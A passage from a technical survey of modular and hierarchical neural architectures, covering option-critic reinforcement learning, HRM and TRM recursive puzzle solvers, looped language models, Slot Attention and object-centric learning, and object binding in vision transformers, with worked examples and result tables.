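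### Options that end after one step

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible over time. A robot crossing a building makes thousands of small movements, and it might learn faster if an upper level chose goals such as reaching the next door and a lower level worked out the movements. An option is a formal version of such a subroutine. It has three parts:

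- a start condition, which is the set of states in which the option is available;
- a policy, which chooses actions while the option is running;
- a stopping rule β(s), the probability that the option ends in state s.

An upper-level policy picks an option, follows it until its stopping rule ends it, and then picks again.

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) used gradient descent to learn the options' policies and stopping rules together, with every option available in every state. A critic estimates the future reward from each choice, and training makes an option's actions more or less likely according to these estimates. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the method needs no subgoals or extra rewards, and it worked in a small four-room world, a pinball game and Atari games.

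The stopping rule is where the hierarchy tends to fall apart. Let Q(s, o) be the expected reward from continuing with option o in state s, and V(s) the expected reward from choosing an option afresh. The update changes the stopping probability in proportion to

−(Q(s, o) − V(s) + η),

where η is zero in the original method. Suppose two options are worth 10 and 9.8 in some state, and the upper level always picks the better one, so V is 10. If the agent is following the option worth 9.8, the bracket is −0.2 and the stopping probability rises. If it is following the better option, the bracket is zero and nothing changes. Since no option can be worth more than the best one, the bracket is never positive, and the update in a given state can raise the stopping probability there but never lower it. Options become shorter until they last a single step, and the upper level is then choosing every action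 itself.

*Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) gives a more general reason why options tend to disappear when trained only for reward, which is that an agent can solve any such task optimally with single actions. In the opposite failure, one option does everything. Its policy can be as complex as the whole task requires, and the reward doesn't favor using a second option. An option that gets ahead early also gets more training, much as in module collapse. *Attention Option-Critic* (2022) tries to prevent both failures by letting each option attend to different aspects of the agent's observations, which in effect gives the options different start conditions.

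Another remedy is a deliberation cost, a positive η that penalizes switching. With η = 0.5, the bracket for the option worth 9.8 becomes 0.3, so its stopping probability falls. The agent learns to switch only when another option is better by more than 0.5. This keeps options long, but their length then depends on the designer's choice of η. Longer options require fewer decisions but are slower to react to changes.

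With enough training, an agent without options can earn as much reward as an agent with them. A fair comparison therefore has to include how fast the agents learn, or whether the options help in new tasks, and not only the final scores.

### A slow module and a fast module

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) applies two levels to puzzles. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, took the idea from brain areas that work at different speeds. Their model has 27 million parameters and two recurrent modules, each with its own state. For an input x, the updates are

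z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x), repeated T times,

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L), once.

The slow module's state, z_H, is meant to hold an abstract plan, while the fast module, f_L, carries out detailed computations. z_H stays fixed during these computations, and then the slow module updates it. Wang, Li and colleagues argue that an ordinary recurrent network soon settles into a state that hardly changes, so its later steps are wasted. They say each update to z_H makes the fast module's state start changing again. After several cycles, the model produces its answer from z_H.

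An outer loop passes the states of both modules back into the model for up to 16 rounds. During training, the loss applies to the answer after every round, but gradients do not flow from one round to the previous one.

HRM drew attention for its result on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some transformation, and the solver has to apply the same transformation to a new grid. HRM solved 40.3% of the public evaluation puzzles, compared with 34.5% for o3-mini-high, an OpenAI language model of the time. HRM was trained on about 1,000 examples and altered copies of them, without any pretraining on text.

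ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, then tested HRM on hidden puzzles. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports scores of 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. To find out where the performance came from, the researchers changed one part at a time. When they replaced both modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, without tuning it, the score was within about five points of HRM's. HRM used more computation, which may explain part of the gap. With a single round of the outer loop, the two models scored the same.

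The outer loop mattered much more. A second round raised the score by 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled it. Most of this benefit came from using more rounds during training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single round, even when both used only one round to answer.

The training data explained much of the rest of HRM's performance. HRM trains on a puzzle's example pairs beforehand, then solves the puzzle without receiving them again, using a learned label that identifies the puzzle. It can therefore only attempt puzzles whose examples were in its training data. When ARC Prize trained it only on the examples from the evaluation puzzles, it still reached 31%, compared with 41% when 560 other puzzles were included. The model had mostly learned each puzzle's transformation separately.

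Other experiments also suggest that the slow module adds little. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed it and doubled the fast module from four layers to eight, and performance stayed about the same. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM can fail a puzzle with only one empty cell. It can get stuck on a wrong answer, and when it finds the right one, it often does so in a single step. They describe this as guessing, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the slow module plans and guides the fast one.

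### One small network for both jobs

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, offers a simpler reading of the two states. The slow state is the current answer y, and the fast state z is a kind of scratch pad. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses one two-layer network f for both jobs:

z ← f(x + y + z), repeated six times,

y ← f(y + z), once.

The network can distinguish the two jobs because only the first includes the puzzle x. TRM also sends gradients through all seven applications of the network in a cycle, while HRM uses only the last two of its steps. With 7 million parameters, TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 40.3% and 5.0% for HRM. The TRM paper won the top paper award in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). As with HRM, the network alone does not account for its ARC-AGI-1 score. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) attributes a substantial part of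 that score to voting over many altered copies of each puzzle.

Jolicoeur-Martineau also changed TRM's parts one at a time on a set of very hard Sudokus, with 1,000 puzzles for training.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Sudokus solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 | 55.0 |
| TRM | 5 | 87.4 |
| TRM with separate networks for the two jobs | 10 | 82.4 |
| TRM with seven states | – | 77.6 |
| TRM with one state | – | 71.9 |
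| TRM with gradients through the last two steps only | 5 | 56.5 |

TRM did worse with two separate networks than with one shared network, so splitting it into modules did not help. It did clearly better with two states than with one. The largest effect came from the longer gradient path, which is unrelated to levels of hierarchy. Without it, TRM's score fell almost to HRM's.

The comparison between separate and shared networks is not quite fair, because the separate ones had twice as many parameters and may have overfitted the small training set. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with equal parameter counts. Shared networks did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, while separate networks did slightly better on Sudoku and on predicting Conway's Game of Life, and the two were almost equal on arithmetic. The paper's own model,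 which uses one shared network for two states, reached 59.5% on ARC-AGI-1 after changes that mainly made training more stable.

### Several speeds without two levels

The drop from 87.4% to 71.9% with one state was the best remaining evidence for some kind of hierarchy in these puzzle solvers. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, found a way to avoid it. Their model has a single state s and a single update, which, leaving out a normalization step, is

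s ← (1 − a)s + a f(s + x).

Each element of the state has its own rate a. At a rate of 1, the new output replaces the old value completely, while at the slowest rate, 1/49, the value changes gradually. The model reads its answer from the slower half of the elements. During training, small random changes to the rates discourage the model from relying on their exact values.

With the same number of parameters and amount of computation as TRM, this model solved 92.1% of the Sudokus at its best point in training, compared with 88.3% for a retuned TRM. By the end of training, TRM had fallen to 77.3%, and the new model only to 91.2%. These figures are averages over only two runs, but the differences are large. On ARC-AGI-1, the new model scored 50.0%, above TRM's published 44.6%.

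The ablations help explain what the second state contributed. With every rate set to 1, the model solved over 99% of the training Sudokus but only 55.0% of the test ones. Giving all elements the same slow rate, 1/7, raised test accuracy to 81.9%, and the range of rates added another nine points. Glass and colleagues conclude that the slowly changing answer in TRM mainly prevents overfitting. A difference in speed is therefore useful, but it does not require separate modules or two levels.

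Adding more levels has not helped so far either. In *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026) added an intermediate state to HRM, TRM and a related model but found no consistent improvement. They had only one graphics processor, though, and none of their models solved more than a few puzzles, with or without the extra level, so more levels might still help.

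### The same test in language models

Puzzle solvers trained on a thousand examples overfit easily, so a hierarchy might be more useful with more data. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, using language models with 730 million parameters that run their middle layers eight times. One version updated a single state in all eight runs, while the other updated a fast state in six runs and a slow state in two. Both versions had the same size, computation and training data.

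The hierarchy raised scores by more than one point on three of ten benchmarks and lowered them by more than one point on three others. The largest change was on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, where accuracy fell from 29.2% to 22.0%. Huang and colleagues did not repeat the training with different random seeds, so some of these differences may be due to chance. They also used the same layers for both states, so their model lacks the separate modules of the original HRM.

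HRM's developers report evidence in favour of separate modules. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with one billion parameters and compared it with other designs that used about the same training computation. Their model scored 82.2% on DROP, a test of reading comprehension, against 76.2% for a transformer that repeats all its layers and 77.0% for an ordinary transformer with three billion parameters. On school mathematics problems, it scored nearly nine points higher than the ordinary transformer.

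Their comparison with a shared module, in the style of TRM, is less clear. At one billion parameters, the shared version trained unstably and did much worse. At 0.6 billion, it did slightly better than separate modules on most tests but needed twice the computation, because each step ran all of the model's layers instead of half of them. Overall, the results are the best evidence for a built-in hierarchy at equal computation, but they come from the company that developed the design, and Huang and colleagues had not finished their own test of separate modules.

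*Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (Han, 2026) reports a much larger advantage. A two-speed language model reached a loss of 4.18, while a single-speed loop with about the same number of parameters stayed near 7.6 in all five runs. A loss of 7.6 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2,000, so the single-speed model had barely learned to predict text. The single-state loops of Huang and colleagues trained normally, which suggests that Han's single-speed model failed for some reason other than its lack of levels.

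### Which state holds the solution

A hierarchy that does not improve the score could still divide the work in a way an engineer could use. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, looked for such a division in the published HRM models. Recurrent transformers with one state were about as good as HRM at Sudoku, and one was slightly better. But HRM's two states behaved differently when the researchers interfered with them.

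In Sudoku, the developing solution was mainly in the slow state. Freezing that state early on lowered the share of correct cells by 9.1 points, while freezing the fast state had almost no effect. In mazes, the fast state carried the developing path. When Rodrigues and Kang replaced it with the fast state from a different maze, from the fourth step onward, the share of valid paths fell by 43 to 56%. Replacing the slow state had little effect until the final step, when the model reads out its answer.

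The two states are therefore partly separable, but an engineer cannot tell from the names "planner" and "worker" what each will contain, or remove one and keep the other's function intact. On Sudoku, erasing the fast state at every step did about as much damage as erasing the slow one.

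## Splitting a scene into object slots

HRM has two states with different roles, and what each one holds depends on the puzzle. Object-centric models also have several states, called slots, but each slot has the same role: it is meant to describe one object in a scene, and it can describe any object. The same weights process every slot, so slots separate the contents of a representation rather than the functions of the network.

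### Which features belong together

Suppose a layer has four units that respond to red, green, apples and pears. A picture of a red apple and a green pear activates all four, but so does a picture of a green apple and a red pear. Even though each feature has its own unit, the layer has lost the information about which colour goes with which fruit. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) uses this example to illustrate the binding problem, which is that ordinary networks cannot flexibly combine information spread across their units.

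A layer could instead have a unit for every combination, such as "red apple". But ten colours and ten shapes would take 100 units, and the unit for a combination that never occurred in training would be untrained. Slots repeat the whole set of features for each object, so one slot holds red and apple while another holds green and pear.

Greff and colleagues divide the problem into three parts: splitting the input into objects, keeping the features of different objects separate, and using the objects to draw new inferences. They attribute the difficulty to routing. The architecture and weights largely determine where information goes, and both are fixed after training, but objects appear in different places in each image. Csordás and colleagues suspected a similar obstacle in the double-addition task, where networks learned two adders instead of sending both pairs of numbers to one. Slot-based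 models have the routing built in.

### How slots compete for patches

Most later work builds on a method that Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. A convolutional network first turns the image into N vectors x₁ to x_N, one for each patch, which include the patch's position. The K slots s₁ to s_K start as random draws from a single Gaussian distribution, whose mean and spread the model learns. Three learned linear maps, k, q and v, convert patches and slots into vectors of the same length D. The method then repeats four steps, usually three times:

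1. Compute a score for every patch i and slot j, Mᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ) · q(sⱼ)/√D.
2. Divide each patch among the slots with a softmax, Aᵢⱼ = e^(Mᵢⱼ)/Σₗ e^(Mᵢₗ).
3. For each slot, average the patches according to its shares, uⱼ = Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ v(xᵢ)/Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ.
4. Compute the new slot from the old slot and uⱼ with a small recurrent network, the same one for all slots.

The softmax in the second step makes the slots compete for patches. The slots' shares of each patch add up to 1, so one slot can take a larger share only if the others get less. In ordinary attention, each slot would spread its attention over the patches independently, and two slots could both attend to the same ones.

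For example, suppose an image has four patches. Patches 1 and 2 show a red ball and have the vector (2, 0), while patches 3 and 4 show a green cube and have the vector (0, 2). The two slots start at (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). To keep the numbers simple, let k, q and v leave vectors unchanged, ignore the factor √D, and let the average replace the old slot. Patch 1 then scores 2 for the first slot and 1 for the second, so the softmax assigns 73% of the patch to the first slot. The table shows how the first slot changes. The second slot changes symmetrically.

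| Round | Share of each ball patch | Share of each cube patch | First slot afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | (1.46, 0.54) |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.14 | (1.73, 0.27) |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | (1.90, 0.10) |

A small difference from the random start grows until each slot has almost exactly one object. If both slots had started at the same point, each would have received half of every patch in every round, and they would have stayed identical. Since the starting points of all slots come from the same distribution, an engineer can add more slots after training.

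To train the model, Locatello and colleagues add a decoder that draws each slot separately. From slot j it produces a picture cⱼ and a mask, which says how strongly the slot claims each pixel. Another softmax turns the masks into shares mⱼ that add up to 1 at each pixel, and the reconstructed image is

x̂ = Σⱼ mⱼcⱼ.

The loss is the mean squared difference between x̂ and the original image, and contains no information about objects. But a slot is a short vector, and it can describe pixels that share a colour, a shape and a position more compactly than it can describe an arbitrary selection of pixels.

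Locatello and colleagues measured success with the adjusted Rand index, which compares the predicted grouping of pixels with the true one and is 0% for a random grouping and 100% for a perfect one. Slot Attention scored 98.8% on images of up to six simple solids, and 98.5% when colour was removed from the images. When an ordinary feedforward network produced the slots instead, the score was 60.4%. A model trained with seven slots on up to six objects still worked well with eleven slots on up to ten objects.

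Slots thus guarantee reuse, which ordinary training often fails to produce. What the network learns about drawing a ball applies to every slot. Each capsule, in contrast, stands for a particular kind of part or object.

### When slots provably find the objects

Success on simple solids doesn't explain why reconstruction should recover the real objects. The impossibility theorem for disentanglement rules this out without further assumptions. Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, make assumptions about how objects produce an image, and none about which objects tend to appear together. Suppose K objects, each described by a vector zₖ of M numbers, produce an image with pixels xₙ. The two main assumptions are:

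- Each pixel depends on at most one object at a time. If ∂xₙ/∂zₖ is not zero, then ∂xₙ/∂zⱼ is zero for every other object j.
- The pixels of one object always share information. However someone divides them into two groups, the numbers needed to draw each group separately, added together, exceed the numbers needed to draw the whole object.

Brady and colleagues prove that if an encoder loses no information and its decoder lets each pixel depend on only one slot, then each slot contains all the information about exactly one object and none about the others. The order of the slots and the way each one encodes its object remain arbitrary.

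To see why by counting dimensions, suppose a ball and a cube are each described by three numbers, and a model has two slots that hold three numbers each. Suppose also that the first slot draws the left half of the ball, and the second draws the right half and the whole cube. The ball's position affects both halves, so both slots have to store it. But the cube already takes up all three numbers in the second slot. The model would therefore lose information, which contradicts the assumption that the encoder loses none.

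To measure how far a decoder is from meeting the condition on pixels, Brady and colleagues add up, over all pixels and all pairs of slots,

‖∂xₙ/∂zₖ‖ · ‖∂xₙ/∂zⱼ‖.

A pixel that responds to two slots with strengths of 0.5 and 0.2 adds their product, 0.1, to the sum, and a pixel that responds to only one slot adds nothing. Among 180 small networks, those that brought both this sum and the reconstruction error close to zero recovered the true slots. Slot Attention and two other models showed the same trend on images of simple shapes, although they were not trained to reduce the sum. Calculating the sum takes too much computation for large models.

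Real images break the proof's assumptions because two objects can affect the same pixel through glass, in reflections, and at edges where one object hides another. The proof also requires slots with no spare room, but the tested models used 16 numbers for objects with five properties. Their slots did contain information about other objects, which the decoder presumably ignored. Clean masks therefore don't establish that the slots themselves are separate.

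### New combinations of known objects

A slot model might find the objects in familiar scenes and still fail on new combinations of them. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to training data that contain every possible state of each object but only some of the combinations. It shows that two further conditions are sufficient for a model to generalize to the other combinations.

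The first condition is that the decoder must be additive, meaning it draws each slot separately and adds up the resulting images. How it draws one object then can't depend on what else is in the scene, so it also draws new combinations correctly. Slot Attention's decoder isn't additive, because the softmax over masks makes each slot's share of a pixel depend on the other slots.

The encoder needs its own condition, because ordinary training doesn't force it to recognize combinations it has never seen. Wiedemer and colleagues in effect use the model to produce its own training data for the missing combinations. They mix slots from two training images into a new set z′, which the decoder renders as an image x′. An extra loss, the average of ‖g(x′) − z′‖², trains the encoder g to recover the slots from x′.

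They tested these changes on images of two shapes that never overlap. The table shows how much of the variation in the true object properties the slots explained, and how well the model reconstructed the images, where 1 is perfect. On familiar combinations, every version scored 0.99 on both.

| Model | Object properties, new combinations | Reconstruction, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | 0.81 | 0.71 |
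| With additive decoder | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| With extra loss as well | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| With fixed starting slots as well | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Slots alone were not enough for good generalization, even in a world of two shapes. Most of the improvement in the object properties came from the extra loss, which changes the training rather than the architecture. The additive decoder cannot represent one object hiding another, and mixing slots at random can produce impossible scenes, such as one with two backgrounds.

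### From simple shapes to photographs

Slot Attention fails on realistic images. Seitzer, Horn and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*, tested it on MOVi, a collection of computer-generated scenes with detailed scanned objects. Slot Attention found the objects about as well as a method that cuts each image into regular blocks regardless of its content. On photographs, its slots did not match objects.

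A larger encoder did not help Slot Attention. When Seitzer and colleagues gave it a vision transformer, which applies attention to image patches, training from random weights diverged, and starting from a pretrained transformer produced striped masks. They suspect the loss is the cause, because a model can quickly reduce pixel error by matching colours, and colour is a poor guide to object boundaries in photographs.

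Their model, DINOSAUR, instead has the slots reconstruct feature vectors from DINO, a vision transformer pretrained on images without labels. DINO produces one vector for each image patch, and these vectors vary little within an object, even when its colours vary a lot. The loss is ‖y − h‖², where h stands for the DINO vectors and y is the decoder's output. DINOSAUR was the first slot model to work on varied photographs with no labels, motion or depth. Methods without slots could already locate objects in photographs without labels, but DINOSAUR located at least one object correctly in 67% of images from COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, compared with 59% for the better of two such methods. An encoder trained from scratch did about as well as the pretrained one, so the essential change was in what the slots had to reconstruct.

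Later models vary parts of this design, and *QASA* (2026) lists the reconstruction target, the decoder and the training strategy among the main lines of work. When Seitzer and colleagues let the pretrained encoder keep learning, the slots stopped following objects. Tian, Yang and colleagues explain in *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* (2025) that reconstruction needs features that stay the same during training. A successor, FT-Dinosaur, uses two copies of the pretrained transformer, one that provides fixed targets and one that learns.

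Video adds information that photographs lack, because the parts of an object usually move together. According to *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), SAVi and SAVi++ train with motion and depth, while Slot Contrast trains each slot to stay with the same object from one frame to the next, which makes tracking more reliable. *Dual-State Slot Attention* (2026) separates an object's appearance, which may change, from its identity.

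### How many objects there are

An engineer has to choose the number of slots in advance. DINOSAUR used seven for COCO, where a photograph often contains dozens of objects, so many of the slots have to cover more than one. *Object-centric Learning with Cyclic Walks between Parts and Whole* (2023) reports that when its model has more slots than it needs, the extra ones attend to unimportant details along edges.

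The right number of slots also depends on what counts as an object. *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots* (2023) gives the example of a tree, which can count as one object or as many, with each branch and leaf separate, depending on the task. Recent proposals try to make the number flexible. *QASA* adapts it to the image, *When Slots Compete* (2026) merges slots, and *HSA* (2026) arranges them in a hierarchy with several levels of detail.

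Even with enough slots, a model may put two dogs in the same slot because they have similar features. The decoder affects how often this happens. DINOSAUR with a transformer decoder tended to group things of the same kind, while a simpler decoder that handles each slot separately was better at telling individuals apart. On the PASCAL VOC photo dataset, the transformer version's masks overlapped with whole classes by 51% on average and with individual objects by 44%. For the simpler decoder, the two figures were almost equal, at 41% and 40%.

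Results can also differ between training runs. When Locatello and colleagues trained their model five times on images of Tetris-like blocks, one run divided the images into stripes, and they left it out of the reported average of 99.5%. This failure is easy to notice because the reconstruction error is much higher. In *Shepherding Slots to Objects*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023) describe inconsistent learning as a general problem for models that train on single images, where background noise can interfere with the slots. SLATE, another slot model, got worse on photographs with more training, so Seitzer and colleagues had to stop training early.

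### Segmentation models find objects better

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether slots are still the best way to separate objects. It compares slot models with two segmentation models, HQES and SAM, on the MOVi scenes. Segmentation models learn from images with the objects already marked and can then outline objects of any kind in new images. The table shows the adjusted Rand index and the mean overlap between each true object and the best predicted mask, both in per cent. MOVi-C has 3 to 10 objects per scene and MOVi-E has 11 to 23.

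| Model | Rand index, MOVi-C | Overlap, MOVi-C | Rand index, MOVi-E | Overlap, MOVi-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAUR | 67.0 | 34.5 | 71.1 | 24.2 |
| FT-Dinosaur | 73.3 | 44.2 | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES | 79.3 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| SAM | 79.7 | 73.5 | 84.7 | 69.7 |

The comparison is uneven because slot methods learn without marked objects. But HQES needed only about 151,000 training images, and where the separation comes from hardly matters to an engineer who just wants separate objects. Once a segmentation model has cut out the objects, the same pretrained encoder can process each one separately. This gives each object its own vector, like a slot, and the number of vectors varies with the scene.

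Rubinstein and colleagues then tested whether separating objects is useful. Image classifiers often rely on the background, for instance by recognizing a water bird from the water. The researchers masked everything except one object and had CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, classify what remained. The hard part is picking the right object from all the masks. One version picked the mask for which several classifiers were most certain of their answer. Another picked the mask that made the correct answer most likely. This requires knowing the answer, so it only indicates what perfect selection would achieve. The table shows accuracy in per cent, measured for Waterbirds on the hardest group of images.

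| Masks and selection | Waterbirds | ImageNet-9 | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masks | 83.6 | 91.9 | 17.6 |
| FT-Dinosaur, by certainty | 83.8 | 84.0 | 52.4 |
| HQES, by certainty | 86.8 | 88.6 | 60.4 |
| FT-Dinosaur, using the correct answer | 92.1 | 93.8 | 57.7 |
| HQES, using the correct answer | 96.0 | 95.2 | 68.0 |

Masks from the segmentation model were better than slot masks in every case. But when the method had to select an object without knowing the correct answer, both kinds of mask lowered accuracy on ImageNet-9, because it sometimes picked the wrong object. The large improvement on ImageNet-D remained with or without the correct answer. Separating objects helps when the background is very misleading, and the main obstacle is then knowing which object matters.

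Rubinstein and colleagues also used separated objects to diagnose a data set. CounterAnimals contains animals on typical backgrounds, such as polar bears on snow, and on unusual ones, such as polar bears on dirt. CLIP was 15 points less accurate on the unusual images. After HQES removed the backgrounds, a gap of 8.5 points remained, so the animals in the unusual images seem to be harder to recognize for other reasons too.

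### Slots against general encoders

Rubinstein and colleagues complained in 2025 that almost nobody had demonstrated the benefits usually claimed for object-centric models, such as learning from fewer examples. In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) tested some of these claims by generating images in three styles and asking questions about the objects in them. In the CLEVRTex style, an object's shape, size and material give 192 possible combinations. One fifth of these appeared only in the test. Training used 80% of the 192 combinations in the easy version, 40% in the medium one and 20% in the hard one.

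A transformer answered the questions from one of two representations of the image. The dense one was 256 patch vectors from DINOv2, a newer version of DINO. The other was seven slots trained to reconstruct those vectors. The table shows accuracy in per cent on new combinations of properties.

| Question-answering model | Image representation | CLEVRTex, easy | CLEVRTex, hard | Super-CLEVR, easy | Super-CLEVR, hard | MOVi-C, easy | MOVi-C, hard |
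|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | Dense | 69.5 | 50.0 | 60.9 | 49.7 | 57.5 | 51.4 |
| Two layers | Slots | 76.5 | 55.6 | 60.6 | 50.9 | 58.5 | 53.0 |
| Five layers | Dense | 85.4 | 55.4 | 68.1 | 51.7 | 60.0 | 54.0 |
| Five layers | Slots | 82.5 | 55.5 | 64.6 | 52.1 | 59.2 | 54.0 |

With the small question-answering model, slots were better in almost every case. With the larger one, the dense representation was better on the easy versions and the two were practically equal on the hard ones. The seven slot vectors also take much less computation to process than the dense representation's 256. On the easy Super-CLEVR data, the dense representation needed 1.5 times the computation to match the best result with slots, and three times the computation to beat it by 3.5 points. On the hard versions, it often did no better than the slots even with three times the computation.

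To test whether slots help only because they compress the image, Kapl and colleagues reduced the dense representation to seven vectors in two other ways. On the medium CLEVRTex data with the small model, slots improved accuracy by 12.3 points over the full dense representation. A learned attention layer with seven outputs lowered it by 4.8 points, and seven clusters of similar patches lowered it by 9.1. This is good evidence that grouping by object matters. However, the slots had been trained beforehand on images from the benchmark, while the attention layer learned from the questions alone. The computation figures also cover only the question-answering model.

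Slots also needed fewer images. On the easy MOVi-C data, the dense representation matched them only when it was used with the larger question-answering model and all 40,000 training images. For both representations, variety mattered more than quantity. Training on about 16,000 images that covered 80% of the combinations generally worked at least as well as training on 40,000 that covered 40%.

Kapl and colleagues also gave the question-answering model a perfect list of every object's true properties. It correctly answered almost 100% of questions about new combinations on the easy CLEVRTex data, but only about 80% on the hard data. Even perfect separation of the objects therefore does not guarantee that the next network will use them in a way that generalizes. The standard slot model scored about 55% on the hard data, so separating the objects and answering questions about them both still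 cause errors.

### Slots for prediction and control

A world model predicts how a scene will change, so an agent can try out actions before taking them. Slots seem well suited to this because one learned rule for how objects move and collide could apply to every slot, as long as each object stays in its slot over time.

The evidence so far supports a limited benefit. Kapl and colleagues cite two studies of reinforcement learning in which object-centric representations helped mostly in tasks that depend on how objects affect each other. In one, an agent that arranged objects on a table with a robot arm also handled more objects than it had seen in training. In a third study, a world model with slots was better at new combinations, but it is unclear which part of its design was responsible. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* uses slots to search through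 possible sequences of actions, and *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) examines how slot quality affects the world model built on the slots.

### Binding without slots

A general encoder might also solve the binding problem on its own. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained a probe to decide from the feature vectors x and y of two patches whether they belong to the same object. The probe computes

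σ(xᵀWy + b),

where σ turns any number into a probability and only W and b are learned. On DINOv2 it was right for 90.2% of pairs. Always answering "different" would be right for 72.6%, since most pairs of patches come from different objects. A probe that simply added up contributions from the two patches did clearly worse, so the information lies in how the two vectors relate. This is also the kind of comparison that attention makes.

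Not every encoder has this property. The score was 84.2% for a transformer trained to classify images, 82.9% for CLIP and only 76.3% for MAE, which learns to fill in missing patches. Binding depends on the training objective and does not follow from the architecture alone. It also changes from layer to layer. In an image with three red cars and a red boat, the middle layers of DINOv2 grouped patches by individual object, while later layers increasingly grouped all the cars together.

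To test whether DINOv2 uses this information, Li and colleagues shuffled the part of each patch's vector that the probe uses among the patches of an image. The accuracy of outlining individual objects, measured as overlap, fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and DINOv2's own training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. Replacing each patch's part with the true average for its object raised the overlap to 37.0%. Shuffling also disturbs anything else stored in the same directions, and Li and colleagues do not consider it established that the information plays a causal role in later tasks. The result resembles those of Saha and colleagues, who found a useful separation in a subspace rather than in single units.

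A reply from October 2026 shows how incomplete this binding is. Two random patches of one object are usually close together, so a probe can score well by linking neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, therefore measured how the probe's answer depends on the distance d between two patches of the same object. The probability of answering "same" closely followed the curve

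P = a·e^(−d/λ) + c.

For DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, P fell on COCO photographs from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 for patches more than 15 apart. The probe was trained on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, so a P of 0.44 slightly favors two separate objects. In a separate measurement, the probe correctly classified 97.5% of pairs within objects of two to four patches but only 61.6% within objects of 64 patches or more.

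Some fading with distance is expected because neighbouring patches look alike. But the probe was also 12 to 13 points worse at telling apart two objects of the same class, such as two chairs, than two of different classes, such as a chair and a table. This difference remained when Singal compared only pairs at similar distances. Measuring only how similar the patches are gave a difference about half as large. Part of what looks like binding is therefore information about the class of object a patch shows. The same confusion between object and class puts two dogs into one slot, so DINOSAUR may get it from the features it reconstructs.

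Slots can find objects even when the probe detects little binding. Seitzer and colleagues trained DINOSAUR on features from several encoders, including a smaller version of MAE. With MAE features, its masks overlapped with individual objects by 28.1% on COCO, about the same as the 27.9% with DINO features, though the Rand index was lower (37.7% versus 40.9%). So competition between slots seems to do more than read out a grouping the encoder has already made.

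### Built-in structure and general methods

In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that methods that make good use of growing computation eventually overtake methods with built-in human knowledge. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He argues that built-in knowledge typically helps at first but later holds progress back. He includes objects among the ideas that researchers should not build in, because a system should be able to discover them itself.

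Much of the history of slots fits this argument. Slot Attention worked on simple shapes but failed on photographs. It improved when given features from a general encoder trained on many images. Models trained on large sets of labeled images then separated objects better than slot models did. General encoders also contained some information about objects without any slots, and with enough varied data and computation they answered questions about new combinations better than slot models did.

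The success of segmentation models is only partial support, though. People had to mark objects in the training images, so human knowledge of objects entered through the data instead of the architecture. Rubinstein and colleagues also built in structure by hand when they chose to encode each cut-out object separately.

The results of Kapl and colleagues do not refute Sutton either, since he predicts an early advantage with little data and computation. The hard versions of their test are more of a challenge to him, because extra computation did not let the dense representation outperform slots there. Computation cannot replace combinations that are missing from the data. But with the larger question-answering model, the advantage of slots also shrank to 0.4 points or less. Slots are therefore most useful when data or computation is scarce, and on present evidence they work best on top of a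 general encoder rather than in place of one.

Sutton's argument is about performance, but an engineer may also want slots because they make it easier to edit individual objects. Deleting a slot removes one object from the reconstruction, and the decoder fills the gap from the remaining slots. To do the same in a dense encoder, the engineer would have to find all the object's patches, including distant ones that the probe tends to miss, and remove whatever attention has copied from them into other patches. Edits to slots aren't perfectly clean either, since Brady and colleagues found traces of other objects in them.

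## Weak linkage and simple interfaces between parts

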